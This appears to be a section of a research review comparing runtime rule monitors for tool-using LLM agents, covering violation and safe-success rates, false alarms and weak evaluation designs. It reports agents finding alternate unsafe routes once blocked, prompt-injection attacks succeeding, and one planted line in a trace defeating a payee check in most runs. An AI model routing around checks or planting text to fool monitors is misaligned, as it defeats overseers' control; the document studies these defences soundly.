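With AgentSpec, only three runs broke a rule instead of 25, but the agent completed just one task, and broke a rule in doing so. A low violation count doesn't show that an agent is useful, since one that made no calls at all would usually have even fewer violations. With Soteria, no runs broke a rule, but the agent failed at its task in 38 of them.

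The last column, which Dantas and colleagues call the safe success rate, is the more useful measure. It is the share of all tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. In one of the 38 studies they surveyed, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes.

Agent-C and Soteria both have published figures of this kind for live agents:

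| Study | Tasks and model | Runs without a violation, before and after adding the system | Tasks completed without a violation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
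| He and colleagues | Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7% → 100% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
| He and colleagues | Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% → 100% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
| He and colleagues | Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.8% → 100% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Each row compares the same model with and without the system. The table can't show whether Soteria is better than Agent-C, because the two teams used different models, rules and versions of the customer-service benchmark. The table omits the SOPBench results because they count permitted and forbidden tasks separately, and the VIGIL results because VIGIL only analysed recordings.

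The last column can rise because the agent completes more tasks, or because it completes the same tasks without breaking rules. In the airline test, Opus 4.6 completed 64% of tasks without Soteria, including those with violations, and 88% with it. On Toolathlon, it completed fewer tasks with Soteria, eight compared with 13, although only five of the 13 were free of violations. He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that safety and usefulness need not be traded off.

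The cause of the gain is harder to determine for Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained four percentage points on the retail tasks with Agent-C, and 7% of its runs without Agent-C had contained a violation. The whole gain could come from tasks that the model was already completing while breaking a rule.

The result also depends on which rules one counts. Xiao and colleagues scored recorded customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 in three domains, counting a task only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. The model succeeded on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but broke a rule in at least one attempt at each of those tasks. Almost all of its successful runs had broken a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A violation count gives this slip the same weight as a refund to the wrong person. When that rule was excluded, the share of tasks completed without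 a violation rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

Soteria's planning also affects cost. With Opus 4.6, it raised the cost of an airline task from 32 cents to 80, because the agent makes a new plan each time the customer writes. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and its cost fell from 97 cents to 43. He and colleagues describe the monitor's delay as negligible.

### When the trace does not contain the history

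The rules above work only if the trace contains the earlier events they refer to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether public benchmarks record enough to check such rules. They fed existing recordings into MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits, and did not run any agents themselves.

Their five general rules require approval before an agent deletes something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device's settings. The rule on deletion, for example, is

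$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall x\,\big(\textit{destroy}(x) \Rightarrow \mathsf{O}\,\textit{approved}(x)\big)$$

The recordings came from AgentDojo, the benchmark Ray used, and from STAC, a collection of 483 runs in which harmless-looking calls lead up to a harmful one.

On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1%. They also flagged 36 of 123 runs without an attack, or 29.3%. Of the attacked runs they flagged, 59% were successful attacks. On STAC, they flagged the harmful last step in 347 of the 483 runs, or 71.8%. Two other monitors flagged the same 347, so the result isn't due to a bug in MonPoly. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

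The false alarms on AgentDojo have a simple cause. Its recordings contain no approvals, so $\textit{approved}(x)$ is always false and the rule reduces to

$$\mathsf{G}\;\forall x\;\neg\textit{destroy}(x)$$

A list of forbidden words would do equally well. In the banking tasks, where ordinary customers also move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. The recordings lack timestamps, so a monitor can't check a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old".

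Rules that used more of the history, such as one that checked where the agent found a payee, did better when the trace contained that history. But outsiders can add text that ends up in the trace, and one planted line defeated a simple version of the payee check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by accepting a payee only if the record linked it to the lookup that had produced it, without reducing detection or adding false alarms. They conclude that formal monitoring is valuable exactly when the trace contains a trustworthy history, and they propose twelve fields that future benchmarks should record.

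Even with a complete trace, someone has to map tool names to predicates. The team at first treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, which also matched unrelated tools for Slack, a messaging service. After they corrected this and a second matching error, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Studies of AgentDojo can therefore reach very different results, depending on what information the rules use. Li and colleagues report that VIGIL found 99.3% of GPT-4o's violating runs. ContrAgent would have stopped about 77% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, using contracts written without knowledge of the attacks. But the lists of legitimate recipients in those contracts came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed system wouldn't have. The studies also used different selections of attacks. The 77% figure also assumes that the agent would not have tried another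 way after the first blocked call, because the replay stops there.

### How much the results establish

The 100% scores for Agent-C and Soteria follow almost directly from their design, because each system blocks calls that break its formal rules and the evaluation then counts violations of the formalised policy. The scores confirm that the software works as designed, but they are weak evidence that the rules match the written policy. He and colleagues compared their rules with the written policy clause by clause, which is better evidence. However, they also corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so they finished writing the rules after seeing how agents behaved on the benchmark. This probably made the rules more accurate, but a company writing rules for a new policy should expect more gaps.

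Tests are more informative when violations are judged independently of the gate's own rules, and scores on these tests are lower. VIGIL found 69 of 72 human-labelled violations, and ContrAgent caught about three quarters of the unsafe runs in the large SOPBench replay. These are still good results for programs that need a fraction of a second per check once the rules exist.

All four papers are preprints in which the developers test their own systems. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of its three developers work. AgentSpec did worse than the new system in most comparisons in three of the papers, but Kamath and colleagues, for example, wrote the AgentSpec rules for their test themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better ones. The samples are also small. One of the 50 airline tasks changes a score by two percentage points, and He and colleagues'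 main results come from a single attempt at each task. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest grade for certainty, because each rested on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

The main finding is still plausible. For rules about the order of calls, a program with the right record makes fewer mistakes than a language model that has to recall the policy. Customer service is a favourable case because the company has a written policy and the important actions all go through a few tools. Rules that depend on meaning, such as the one on personal data, still need a classifier, which can make mistakes.

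In a stronger test, one team would write the rules from a policy it had not seen tested, and another would label live runs without knowing those rules. Comparing the labels with the results of the rule checks would show how often a run satisfies the formal rules but still breaks the policy, which none of the 100% scores can measure.
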